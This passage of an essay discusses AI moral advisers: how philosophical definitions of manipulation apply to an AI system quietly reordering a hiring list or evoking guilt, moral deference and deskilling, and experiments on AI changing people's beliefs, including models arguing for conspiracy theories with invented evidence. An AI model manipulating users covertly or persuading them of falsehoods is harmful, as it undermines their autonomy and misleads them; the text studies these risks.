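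Liu and colleagues think a narrower adviser would be more realistic, such as one for doctors facing ethical dilemmas. Medicine has trained ethicists, plenty of records, and four widely taught principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. But IBM's Watson, which suggested diagnoses and treatments, is a discouraging precedent. Giubilini and Savulescu had cited it as an example of the technology they had in mind. Liu and colleagues report that it made unsafe and incorrect recommendations for cancer treatment, and that it could not take account of what patients valued because it optimized only for disease-free survival.

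### One adviser for everyone

An adviser that most people used could make their moral views more alike, even if each person entered different values, because they would all share its filters, sources of fact, list of options and way of questioning users. Liu and colleagues expected that only governments and large corporations could afford to build a general moral adviser, and they warn that a state could use one to keep a population's moral judgements in line with an approved profile. Building an adviser on top of an existing language model has since become cheap, but a fairly small number of organisations still train the leading models.

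The jury theorem shows how uniformity could make a group's judgement worse. In the earlier example, a large electorate of independent voters, each barely better than chance, produced a majority that was right about 98% of the time. If they all followed one adviser that was right 90% of the time, each voter would be far more reliable, but they would all be wrong whenever the adviser was wrong, so the majority would be right only 90% of the time.

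The same adviser would instead be a great improvement if the voters began with a shared bias that made their majority almost always wrong. The case for moral enhancement assumes shared biases of this kind, so its supporters have a fair answer to the objection. That answer is less complete where people's errors are independent, or where progress depends on a few people who, like Parks, reject what everyone else believes.

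Volkman and Gabriels propose several mentors in order to protect that kind of disagreement. They compare moral inquiry to science, where each researcher favours a particular hypothesis and the community exposes the bias. Berber also recommends a variety of tools, but because no single approach does well on all three of effectiveness, autonomy and the growth of the user's own moral skills. Having several mentors may not be enough, however, because they could all have the same blind spots if they run on the same language model.

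Liu and colleagues worry about the opposite danger, that advisers which adapt to their users could speed up moral polarisation. An adviser could pose both dangers to some degree if it gave everyone the same few facts and arguments while confirming each person's existing verdict.

Even good advice can go wrong when enough people take it. One donor switching to the second charity may let twenty more people keep their sight, but if a million donors switch in the same week, the charity may run out of surgeons long before it runs out of money, while the girl's charity closes. Any error in the 60% figure would misdirect all of that money at once. A widely used adviser would have to account for the advice it gives everyone else, and none of the designs includes a way to do that.

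## Arguments about manipulation, autonomy and moral deference

A donor who discusses his gifts with an AI moral adviser knows that it may influence him. Other systems could correct a bias without the user knowing, by changing what the user sees or feels. Whether that would count as manipulation depends on the definition, which philosophers dispute. Roughly, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in it. It differs from rational persuasion, which offers reasons the person can assess, and from coercion, which leaves no acceptable alternative.

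Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that designers who want to avoid manipulation will probably build different products if they define it differently. One team might label every attempt at influence, while another might check whether each message gives the user a good reason.

### Four ways to correct one bias

Suppose a manager at an engineering firm decides which job applicants to interview. She believes that only ability should count, but she favours graduates of her own university. Among applicants with equal test scores, she has invited 60% of those graduates and 30% of everyone else. The firm wants its AI system to offset this in-group favouritism, and the system could do so in any of these ways:

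- It shows her the two percentages.
- Whenever she rejects an outsider, it asks whether she would have invited the same person from her own university.
- It moves outsiders up her list of applicants without telling her, because she reads the top of the list most carefully.
- It tells her that capable people lost their chance because of her, and that she should be ashamed.

The guilt message resembles Klenk's example of a digital health assistant that looks at a user's recent purchases and responds, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal".

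If all four methods worked equally well, the same people would get interviews. The definitions differ over which methods would manipulate the manager.

### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and "couldn't easily become aware" of (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, 2018). People can allow for an attempt to steer them only if they know about it. On this view, a decision can be better by the target's own standards and still result from manipulation.

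A system without intentions can easily meet this definition, at least on its simplest reading, because the definition depends on what the target knows. If an algorithm learned by trial and error which list order changes the manager's choices, its influence would be as hidden from the manager as a deliberate manipulator's. But the definition needs to specify what must be hidden. Klenk's candidates are the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism and the way the message was produced. If hiding how the message was produced were enough, all influence from unlabelled AI-written text would be manipulative.

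Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often not hidden. One of his examples, borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that someone who can't resist open pressure has been coerced, while someone who could resist it but gives in has merely acted on a bad reason. This account leaves out much of what people mean when they call a relative manipulative.

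Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If the manager noticed that the firm had rearranged her list, the firm would not count as manipulating her, even though its actions were the same. A government that accepted this definition might also favour teaching people to spot manipulation over restraining those who practise it.

### Moving someone away from an ideal

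Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person believds there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Noggle defines manipulating someone as trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

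For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own ideals for the target. Noggle models this on lying, since someone who asserts what they believe to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. The same technique can therefore be manipulative in one case and harmless in another. Noggle calls it "non-rational counselling" when someone vividly describes starving children to a listener who they think cares too little about them. It would be manipulation if the speaker thought the resulting emotion excessive. On this account, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not manipulate anyone. Noggle condemns such a person for the racism instead, and accepts that sincere influence of this kind may be worse than manipulation.

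Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant recent attempt to define manipulation. It implies that an AI system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, and that only the people behind it can. But suppose the firm's engineers told their system to raise the number of outsiders interviewed, and it discovered guilt messages by trying thousands of variations. Possibly nobody intended to lead the manager astray, in which case, by this definition, nobody manipulated her.

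The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several responses to cases like this. One could accept the result, drop the requirement of intent, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The last option suits the hiring case well, because engineers who let a system search freely for whatever changes behaviour should expect it to find some unpleasant methods.

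### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own definition focuses on why the influencer chose a method. In the 2021 version, someone acts manipulatively if and only if they

1. aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
2. disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

The second condition is about the method, so someone who believes that the target has good reasons to act can still be manipulating them. Parents who bribe a small child to brush its teeth know why brushing matters, but they choose the bribe because it works, so by this definition they are manipulating the child. Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong, and suspects that it is often permissible with young children. One can apply the definition to a product by asking whether its designers would have chosen the same feature if it had shown users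 no reasons.

The wording about aims is hard to apply to machines. In 2021 Klenk doubted that they could aim to reveal reasons, because most AI systems could not even understand causes. That doubt is harder to maintain now that language models can explain causes and answer objections. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) avoids the question of whether machines have aims by defining manipulation in terms of functions instead of intentions. A system manipulates people if its function is to influence them and the purpose of revealing reasons to them does not explain how it does so. A video service that recommends whatever keeps people watching meets this test, regardless of what its designers intended.

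Many chatbots might also count as manipulative under Klenk's definition. If training rewarded a reply because raters enjoyed it, the goal of showing them good reasons may have had little influence on the reply. But raters may have enjoyed it because its reasons were good. Klenk admits that it is hard to keep the definition from covering too many AI systems.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table applies each definition to the manager's case.

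| Method | Hidden influence | Moving someone from an ideal | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the percentages | Not manipulation | Not manipulation if the firm thinks them true and relevant | Depends on why the firm chose them |
| Asking the question | Not manipulation if its purpose is clear | Not manipulation if the firm thinks it relevant | Depends on why the firm chose it |
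| Reordering the list silently | Manipulation | Not manipulation if the firm sincerely thinks it corrects her attention | Usually manipulation |
| Evoking guilt | Not manipulation | Manipulation if the firm thinks the guilt excessive | Manipulation if the firm chose it only because it works |

The definitions differ most clearly over the silent reordering. Under Noggle's definition, the firm can defend it by saying that the manager pays outsiders too little attention and that the new order brings her attention closer to where it should be. This defence fails if the firm falsely labels the list "ranked by test score", because it is then trying to make her believe something false. The firm has a similar defence under Klenk's definition, since applicants near the top get a careful reading and their files contain the reasons for inviting them. If the firm reordered the list to get those files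 read carefully, it was not indifferent to reasons, but it was indifferent if it did so because people tend to pick the first few names whatever the files contain.

Two firms running identical software could therefore get different verdicts, which makes auditing harder. Noggle acknowledges that outsiders can rarely tell whether someone has acted manipulatively, and favours encouraging people to examine their own intentions over punishing them. Companies may be easier to examine than individuals because they keep design documents and test results. A record showing that engineers tried fifty messages and kept the one that changed the most decisions would be good evidence of indifference.

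The same record would count against showing the percentages if the firm had found them that way. Accurate figures can also mislead when they are selective, for example if the firm showed the manager only her worst year. Klenk and the philosopher Moti Gorin discuss a politician who gives voters sound arguments only because such arguments win elections. Klenk regards this as manipulation, but the voters still receive good arguments that they can check, which probably matters more for them than the politician's motive.

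Guilt is harder to judge, because some guilt is appropriate if the manager has turned away dozens of people unfairly, and a friend who said so would not obviously be manipulating her. A machine's rebuke could affect her similarly. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that people tend to experience such output as if an agent had produced it, even when they don't believe one did. But the friend would probably stop once the manager understood, while a system rewarded for changing her behaviour might keep making her feel guilty for as long as that worked.

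Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. A cautious firm could adopt such a standard by using only methods that pass all three definitions. It could still show the manager the percentages and ask her the question, as long as it was open about its purpose and chose both because they would help her see the problem.

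### The case for correcting a bias secretly

Some people might ignore the percentages and resent the question. A defender of the silent reordering could then argue as follows:

1. In-group favouritism already steers the manager's choices.
2. She is unaware of it and never agreed to it.
3. She would reject it if she recognised it, because she believes in hiring on ability.
4. A hidden correction of the right size would bring her choices closer to her own values.
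5. If some hidden influence will steer her in any case, replacing a worse one with a better one does not reduce her autonomy, meaning her ability to govern her life by her own reasons.
6. So the correction does not wrong her, and fairness to the applicants justifies it.

The argument has some force. The hiring manager's list has to be in some order, and even alphabetical order favours somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which manipulation seems to support autonomy. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, feels tempted to return, and stays away because a friend manipulates her. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further, arguing that manipulation doesn't generally undermine autonomy because its targets still make their own choices. In the hiring case, the manager's bias harms applicants, so correcting it is not just an attempt to improve her life for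 her.

Some influence is inevitable, but that does not make every deliberate influence acceptable. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a man travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but this does not entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

#### A bias has no aims

The fifth premise treats a bias and a designer as the same kind of influence, but a bias is not an agent and doesn't use the manager for any purpose. Massimo Renzo, whose views the encyclopedia discusses, holds that manipulators turn people's capacity to act for reasons to their own ends, even when that end is the target's own good. The manager may invite the right applicants, but she does so partly because the firm put them where she would look. An agent can also respond to resistance, whereas a bias would not devise a new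 strategy. If the manager started reading from the bottom of the list, the system could learn to rearrange it again.

This shows that the secret correction can involve a wrong that the bias did not, but not that this wrong is worse than turning away capable people. On a common view, strong enough reasons can defeat or outweigh the presumption against manipulation. Even then, a method that achieves the same result without manipulation is normally better. The case for secrecy therefore depends on evidence that open methods fail, some of which can come from experiments on debiasing.

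#### Consent is missing

The third premise is that the manager would reject her bias if she recognised it. It doesn't follow that she would accept this way of removing it. Someone who wants to drink less hasn't necessarily agreed to let a spouse water down their wine. The manager might prefer to see the percentages, hand the decision to a colleague, or read applications that don't name a university.

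The firm could solve much of this problem by asking her in advance. It might tell her that the system sometimes reorders applicants to offset favouritism, and let her inspect the changes. If she agrees, the influence is no longer hidden in the sense that concerned Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, because she knows about it in general and can easily check the details. The method might still work, since knowing that a list has a deliberate order doesn't make its lower half any easier to read. If she refuses, the firm can no longer so easily justify the correction by appealing to what she would have wanted.

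#### Nobody checks the designer

The fourth premise requires a correction of the right size. Suppose the manager unconsciously gives graduates of her own university *b* extra points on a scale of 100, and the system takes *c* points off their scores. The remaining distortion is |*b* − *c*|, which is smaller than the original only if *c* is between 0 and 2*b*. If her bias is worth 10 points and the system takes off 25, graduates of other universities get an undeserved advantage of 15 points, and her decisions are less fair than before.

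Such an overestimate could easily happen, for example if many graduates of her university had completed a placement at the firm that the test scores did not record. If the system showed her the percentages, she could point this out. If it silently rearranged the list, she would have no reason to, and the error could continue for years. The error could also affect many managers at once. Many players in the 42-country cooperation study did not favour their own nation, and managers may vary in the same way. A uniform correction based on the average would increase the bias of managers who already favour outsiders and create a bias in those who treat everyone alike.

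Under Noggle's definition, a sincere but mistaken designer does not manipulate anyone, so the definition offers no protection here. An independent audit could protect the applicants by comparing decisions on matched files. But an auditor who can measure the bias reliably in this way could usually show the manager the same evidence, which weakens the case for correcting her decisions in secret. The argument for secret correction is strongest where open methods have failed, the harm to others is serious, and someone other than the designer checks the results. It is much weaker as a general justification for AI systems to improve people's judgement.

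### Deferring on morality and deferring on physics

Openness does not remove every concern about AI advice. The manager might ask an AI moral adviser whether her preference is wrong, be told that it is, and believe this only because the adviser said so. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without judging the reasons oneself.

Deference is normal in science. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) gives the example of a physicist who teaches that there are more than four phases of matter. Hardly anyone in the audience will check, yet believing the physicist seems reasonable. It seems odder to believe that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

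Alison Hills explains the difference by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Someone who defers may come to know that an act is wrong without understanding why. This often matters little in physics, where a person can safely use a laser without understanding it, but in ethics people also need to act for the right reasons, justify themselves to others, and recognise the same problem in a new form. If the manager merely accepts that she should not favour her own university, she may go on favouring applicants who share her hobbies or home town. She can apply the point to those cases herself once she understands that the preference is unfair because it has nothing to do with ability.

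Other philosophers argue that moral deference is inauthentic, that it shows a lack of virtue, or that it deprives a community of contributions its members could have made. Deference is also difficult in practice because people who disagree about ethics often disagree about who the experts are, whereas physicists can demonstrate their expertise through successful predictions.

One argument for deference is that it can lead to fairer treatment of the people a decision affects. If the manager judges 70 out of 100 difficult applications fairly and the adviser would judge 90 fairly, she would treat 20 more people fairly by following it. An applicant she rejected unfairly would take little comfort from knowing that she had worked out the decision for herself. Deferring can also show good moral judgement. Judges step aside from cases that involve their relatives, and a manager who knows that she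 favours her own university may act responsibly by letting someone fairer assess applicants from there.

This defence requires her to know that the adviser is the better judge. She could test it for favouritism by giving it pairs of applications that differ only in the university. No comparable test exists for a question such as whether eating meat is wrong. In the 2026 paper, Landes and colleagues also argue that language models are especially unsuitable as authorities because their output reflects patterns in language rather than a commitment to truth. That is a good reason not to trust a model merely because it sounds sincere, but it does not show whether the model is reliable.

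Taking advice often means neither obeying it nor reasoning entirely alone. In their 2024 paper on the design of moral advisers, Landes and colleagues contrast deference with what they call inspiration. One person can tell another that it is raining, or can point to the window so the other sees the rain. The listener's belief depends on the speaker's honesty and competence only in the first case. Even a joke or an unreliable speaker can lead someone to notice a real mistake. A Socratic assistant tries to advise in the second way. Deference can also be partial, as when a manager gives an adviser's opinion some weight alongside reasons she has assessed herself. Experiments can help show whether people defer fully, defer partly or judge the reasons for themselves.

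Relying on a proven better judge is often the responsible choice for a single decision with serious consequences for others. Hills's argument is stronger for a lifetime of decisions, because no adviser will be present every time a person has to notice that something is wrong.

### Whether moral skill decays without practice

Shannon Vallor argues that relying on machines for moral decisions could also damage people's ability to make them. As Landes and colleagues present the argument, people develop moral skill by repeatedly practising, in suitable conditions, noticing what matters in a situation and working out how their principles apply. If an adviser does this for them, they practise less and their skill gradually weakens, which Vallor calls moral deskilling. On her view, no other gain could make up for losing moral skill, because it is part of a good character, whereas learning to use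 a navigation app may make up for losing the ability to read a map.

Landes and colleagues cite research linking constant use of satellite navigation to losing the ability to find one's way, but also evidence that professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play. The players examined unfamiliar moves and then played games themselves, while drivers often just follow instructions. This suggests that how people use a system matters as much as how often they use it. Neither case involves moral judgement, however, and Go players find out whether they have won.

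The argument also assumes that ordinary practice maintains moral skill. The manager had plenty of practice at choosing applicants, but with no feedback on her favouritism she may only have become more confident in it. The silent reordering would also give her no feedback, so her record would look fair without her learning why.

Deskilling means that users become worse than they were before they used an adviser. It is easy to confuse with users learning nothing from the adviser, and so returning to their earlier level when they lose access to it. A test for deskilling would have to distinguish the two.

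Researchers could randomly assign several hundred new managers to work for a year with an AI adviser that gives verdicts, with a Socratic AI assistant, or without AI help. They would measure the managers' judgement at the start and again at the end, after taking the systems away. If the managers who had received verdicts returned to their starting level, they would have learned nothing. If they fell below it and the managers without AI help did not, that would be evidence of deskilling. If they improved, but less than the managers without AI help, they would have missed a chance to develop, which is a real harm but a smaller one than Vallor fears.

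Moral skill is hard to measure when people disagree about the right answers, but some parts of it are easier to test. Researchers could give managers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's university, and count how often the managers treat the two differently. They could also include an unfamiliar problem, such as an applicant recommended by a friend, and see whether managers notice it without a prompt. Testing the managers again after several months without an AI system would show whether a lost skill returns with practice. A one-afternoon experiment could show whether people follow advice, but not whether years of following it would leave them less able to decide without it.

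## Experiments on correcting individual judgement

Most experiments on AI and human judgement take less than an hour, but they can show whether an AI system corrects a mistaken judgement, and sometimes how. The system might supply facts the person lacked, prompt the person to think harder about what they already know, or train a skill they can use later without help. If the facts cause the correction, the effect should shrink when the system withholds them. If harder thinking causes it, a system that encourages reflection should work better than one that does not. If the person has learned a skill, they should judge new cases better even without the system.

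### Supplying facts

The best-known experiments concern conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had thought almost immune to evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, condensed each answer into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50 and randomly assigned the rest to a three-round conversation in which the model either tried to refute the person's own evidence or, as a control, discussed a neutral topic.

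Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level. The researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and average belief had barely changed. Even if the 14% who did not reply had all returned to their original beliefs, a difference of 12.7 points would have remained. Few other experiments on AI and judgement have followed participants for so long after the conversation.

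Only 27% of participants were below the midpoint of the scale after the conversation, so most still leaned towards their theory. The first experiment's effect size (*d* = 1.15) also looks larger than it would be in the general public, because excluding everyone below 50 narrows the spread of the starting scores. In a later experiment of the same kind, the spread after the conversation was 24.6 points. Dividing 16.8 by 24.6 gives a *d* of about 0.7.

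In 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the published analysis did not apply the screening rules as the paper described them, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper. The corrected data still showed the fall of about 20% and its persistence after two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

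*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature at a time to find out why the conversations worked. The first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies cut to about half the length | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
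| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version, in which the model could not cite evidence, clearly did worse than the standard one. The model told more stories and appealed more to empathy instead, but these were less effective. The other versions may also have weakened the effect, since each comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half of it. The version without evidence also kept the model from pointing out flaws in an argument, so the experiment shows that evidence and reasoning matter jointly, but not how much each contributes.

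In a second experiment, with 903 people, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, compared with 1.4 after a chat about something else. A single message therefore produced most of the reduction that a full conversation did.

The version that announced its aim worked about as well as the standard one, which weakens the argument for correcting biases secretly. The effect also did not depend on people treating the AI as an authority. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but that those with fairly low trust still moved by 10.7 points.

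Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran a similar test on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. Two types of AI conversation that checked a participant's claim each worked better than simply telling the participant it was wrong. One was tailored to the participant's information and the other to their values, and their effects did not differ significantly.

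All these theories had been public for years, so plenty of rebuttals were available to the models. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method within eleven days of two attacks: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 participants) and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). Compared with an irrelevant chat, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points, with a *d* of just under 0.4 in each case. A fixed list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point, so facts evidently work much better when they answer the reasons a particular person gives.

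Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on evidence in that case. It more often advised caution while information was scarce, and it asked more questions. It still had an effect, which suggests that good reasoning can partly make up for a lack of facts.

If these conversations also taught people to be more careful with evidence, the benefit should carry over to new events, but the results are mixed. Two months later, after a second gunman was found near Trump, people who had discussed the first attack with the model had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would stay hidden from most people. Among 872 returning participants, the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower among people who had had those conversations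 than in the control groups.

### When the facts are false

A method that works by supplying facts might work just as well with invented ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Because participants started out unsure, their belief had equal room to rise or fall.

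In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference in size that chance could easily explain. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, so their impression of the conversation did not protect them. However, changes of 40 points or more were more common when the model argued against the theory (16% of people, compared with 7%).

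A third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracies fell from about 23% to 6%, and the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points. Part of the change came from conversations where the model began assembling accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. But belief still rose on average, because a model can mislead by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately would miss.

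The last experiment compared models from four companies, each with its normal safeguards in place and permission to invent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 all promoted the theories as instructed and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards against such instructions are therefore possible, but users cannot assume that a given model has them.

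Two findings are more reassuring. When a model immediately corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. People were also reluctant to pass on what they had come to believe. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points. However, these were mock posts, and nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted without the correction, because the researchers could not ethically withhold it.

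### Prompting people to think

Some designers hope AI can improve people's judgement without telling them the answer. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025) had 434 people make decisions in scenarios that tend to bring out cognitive biases, talk once to ChatGPT, and decide again. One group's ChatGPT had a standard system prompt, and the other's had a prompt meant to make users reflect. The standard version reduced the effect of the biases in every scenario, and the reflective version did no better.

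This counts against the idea that what people lack is encouragement to reflect, and so against one of the hopes behind a Socratic assistant. It does not refute that design, because a single exchange leaves little time for questioning, and the standard version may already have made people think. Both groups used ChatGPT, so part of the improvement could have come from deciding a second time. The experiment did not test whether people decided better on later problems without ChatGPT.

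Disagreeing with people may improve their judgement more than asking them to reflect. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* (2025) reports randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from either a neutral version of GPT-4o or one with an open political leaning. People with a partisan assistant were more engaged, performed better and showed less bias, and they gained most when the assistant's politics opposed their own. A likely explanation is that people check a machine's work more carefully when it seems slanted.

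Yet the participants gave the partisan assistants too little credit and the neutral ones too much. A company that chose between them based on user ratings would pick the kind that helped less. Giving people two assistants, one on each side of their own position, closed the gap between perceived and actual help. This gives some support to Volkman and Gabriels' proposal to use several disagreeing mentors for moral questions, though it comes from a different kind of task. The partisan assistants may also have supplied arguments that the neutral ones left out, in which case the benefit did not come from effort alone.

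Forecasting is a useful test of judgement because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant to consult. One version of the assistant followed the methods of people with unusually good forecasting records. Another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. The control group had a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions.

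Both stronger assistants improved accuracy, by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. If sound reasoning had caused most of the improvement, the assistant that lacked it should have done much worse. However, one question distorted the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The quality of the advice may therefore have mattered somewhat, but much of the gain seems to have come from having a capable model to consult. Participants could use the assistant throughout, so they may simply have moved their forecasts towards its numbers. It is unknown whether they would have forecast better on their own afterwards.

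### Training a skill

In *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People*, Yang, Yamashita and colleagues (2024) explicitly aimed to teach people to judge fairly without help. They screened 459 people and kept 99 whose judgements favoured one race or sex. Most played a landlord who had to guess from a photograph and a short profile whether an applicant earned a high income. The researchers told them to rate equal shares of white and non-white applicants as high earners, and measured unfairness as the difference between the two shares. Someone who rated 25.4% of white applicants and 12.2% of non-white applicants as high earners would score 13.2 percentage points.

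One group saw only these percentages, like the hiring manager whose firm shows her her own record. The other group also had an AI tutor, which worked in three steps:

1. It estimated from a participant's answers which features, such as age or occupation, they were relying on.
2. It calculated a set of criteria as close as possible to the participant's own that would treat the groups more equally.
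3. It displayed both sets, along with past cases the participant should have judged differently, chosen to move them towards the fairer criteria as quickly as possible.

After five rounds of feedback and practice, everyone judged 100 profiles without help. Many people in both groups had become fairer, and the tutor had made no significant difference. It did lead more people to reconsider what fairness requires, though 9 of the 49 who used it became less sure what the word meant. One objected that following the "fair" criteria seemed to mean expecting high incomes from people born in Taiwan and low ones from people born in the United States.

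The improvement itself is uncertain because Yang and colleagues had no untreated group. People selected for an extreme score on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing has changed. Participants could also earn a bonus for being fair. The procedure took about 47 minutes, so the final test could not show whether any improvement lasted.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long study of 67 people. In each of three sessions, they judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that could search the web, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start, mostly because they missed more fakes.

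Rani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's help may have weakened people's own ability. Vallor's argument about moral deskilling would predict the same pattern, though the skill here is not a moral one. Three features of the study make this conclusion doubtful. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have done worse by week 4 anyway, because of boredom or harder items. Each person judged only four new items per session. And participants' accuracy before the chatbot responded in each session did not change significantly over the month, although a real loss of skill should have appeared there too. It is safer to conclude that people learned nothing they could use without the chatbot.

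The gain of 21% is also a best case, because the researchers removed 6 of their original 55 items that the chatbot had misjudged before the study began.

### Learning a machine's bias

People can learn from an AI system just by seeing its answers, and what they learn may be wrong. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw sets of twelve faces for half a second each and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A program trained on their answers then labelled 65% of new sets "sad".

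The program exaggerated the bias because doing so improved its score. Suppose 53% of the training answers are "sad" and the pictures give no usable clue. Always answering "sad" will match 53% of them, while answering "sad" at random 53% of the time will match only about 50%. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on random answers with this slight bias, it called every set sad. Human answers were inconsistent but better than random, so the program trained on them exaggerated the bias without calling every set sad.

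A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets, and saw the program's answer after giving their own. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time before this, and 61.4% of the time by the last block of trials. They could not have been copying the program, because they always answered first. A comparison group that saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the program disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did.

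Accurate programs had the opposite effect. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with a program that was always correct. When they worked with one that guessed about 25 points too high, their own estimates rose by 2 points. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments where people used only one of the programs, for longer. These results are the clearest sign that an AI system can train a person's judgement, but they were measured within a session, on a simple visual task with immediate feedback on every trial.

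Participants did not notice how the biased program affected them. They reported that the accurate program had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users to recognise when a program is biased.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they prompted it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After briefly viewing these pictures, people chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed. Nobody tested whether any of these biases lasted beyond the experiment.

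### The gap between these tests and evolved biases

Of the three mechanisms, supplying facts has the strongest support. The experiments used large samples and randomised control groups, and one followed up after two months. Training works for simple perception but has not yet produced a lasting skill in tasks closer to everyday judgement. The evidence for prompting people to think is indirect, and the one experiment that added a request to reflect found no benefit from it.

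Facts are also poorly suited to correcting many evolved biases. Evidence can correct a false belief, such as the belief that the moon landings were staged, but error management theory implies that people with accurate beliefs can still behave in a biased way. A donor who would rather help one visible child than twenty unseen patients already knows that twenty is more than one. None of these experiments tested neglect of the number of victims, omission bias or preference for the present, or asked participants to decide what would be morally right.

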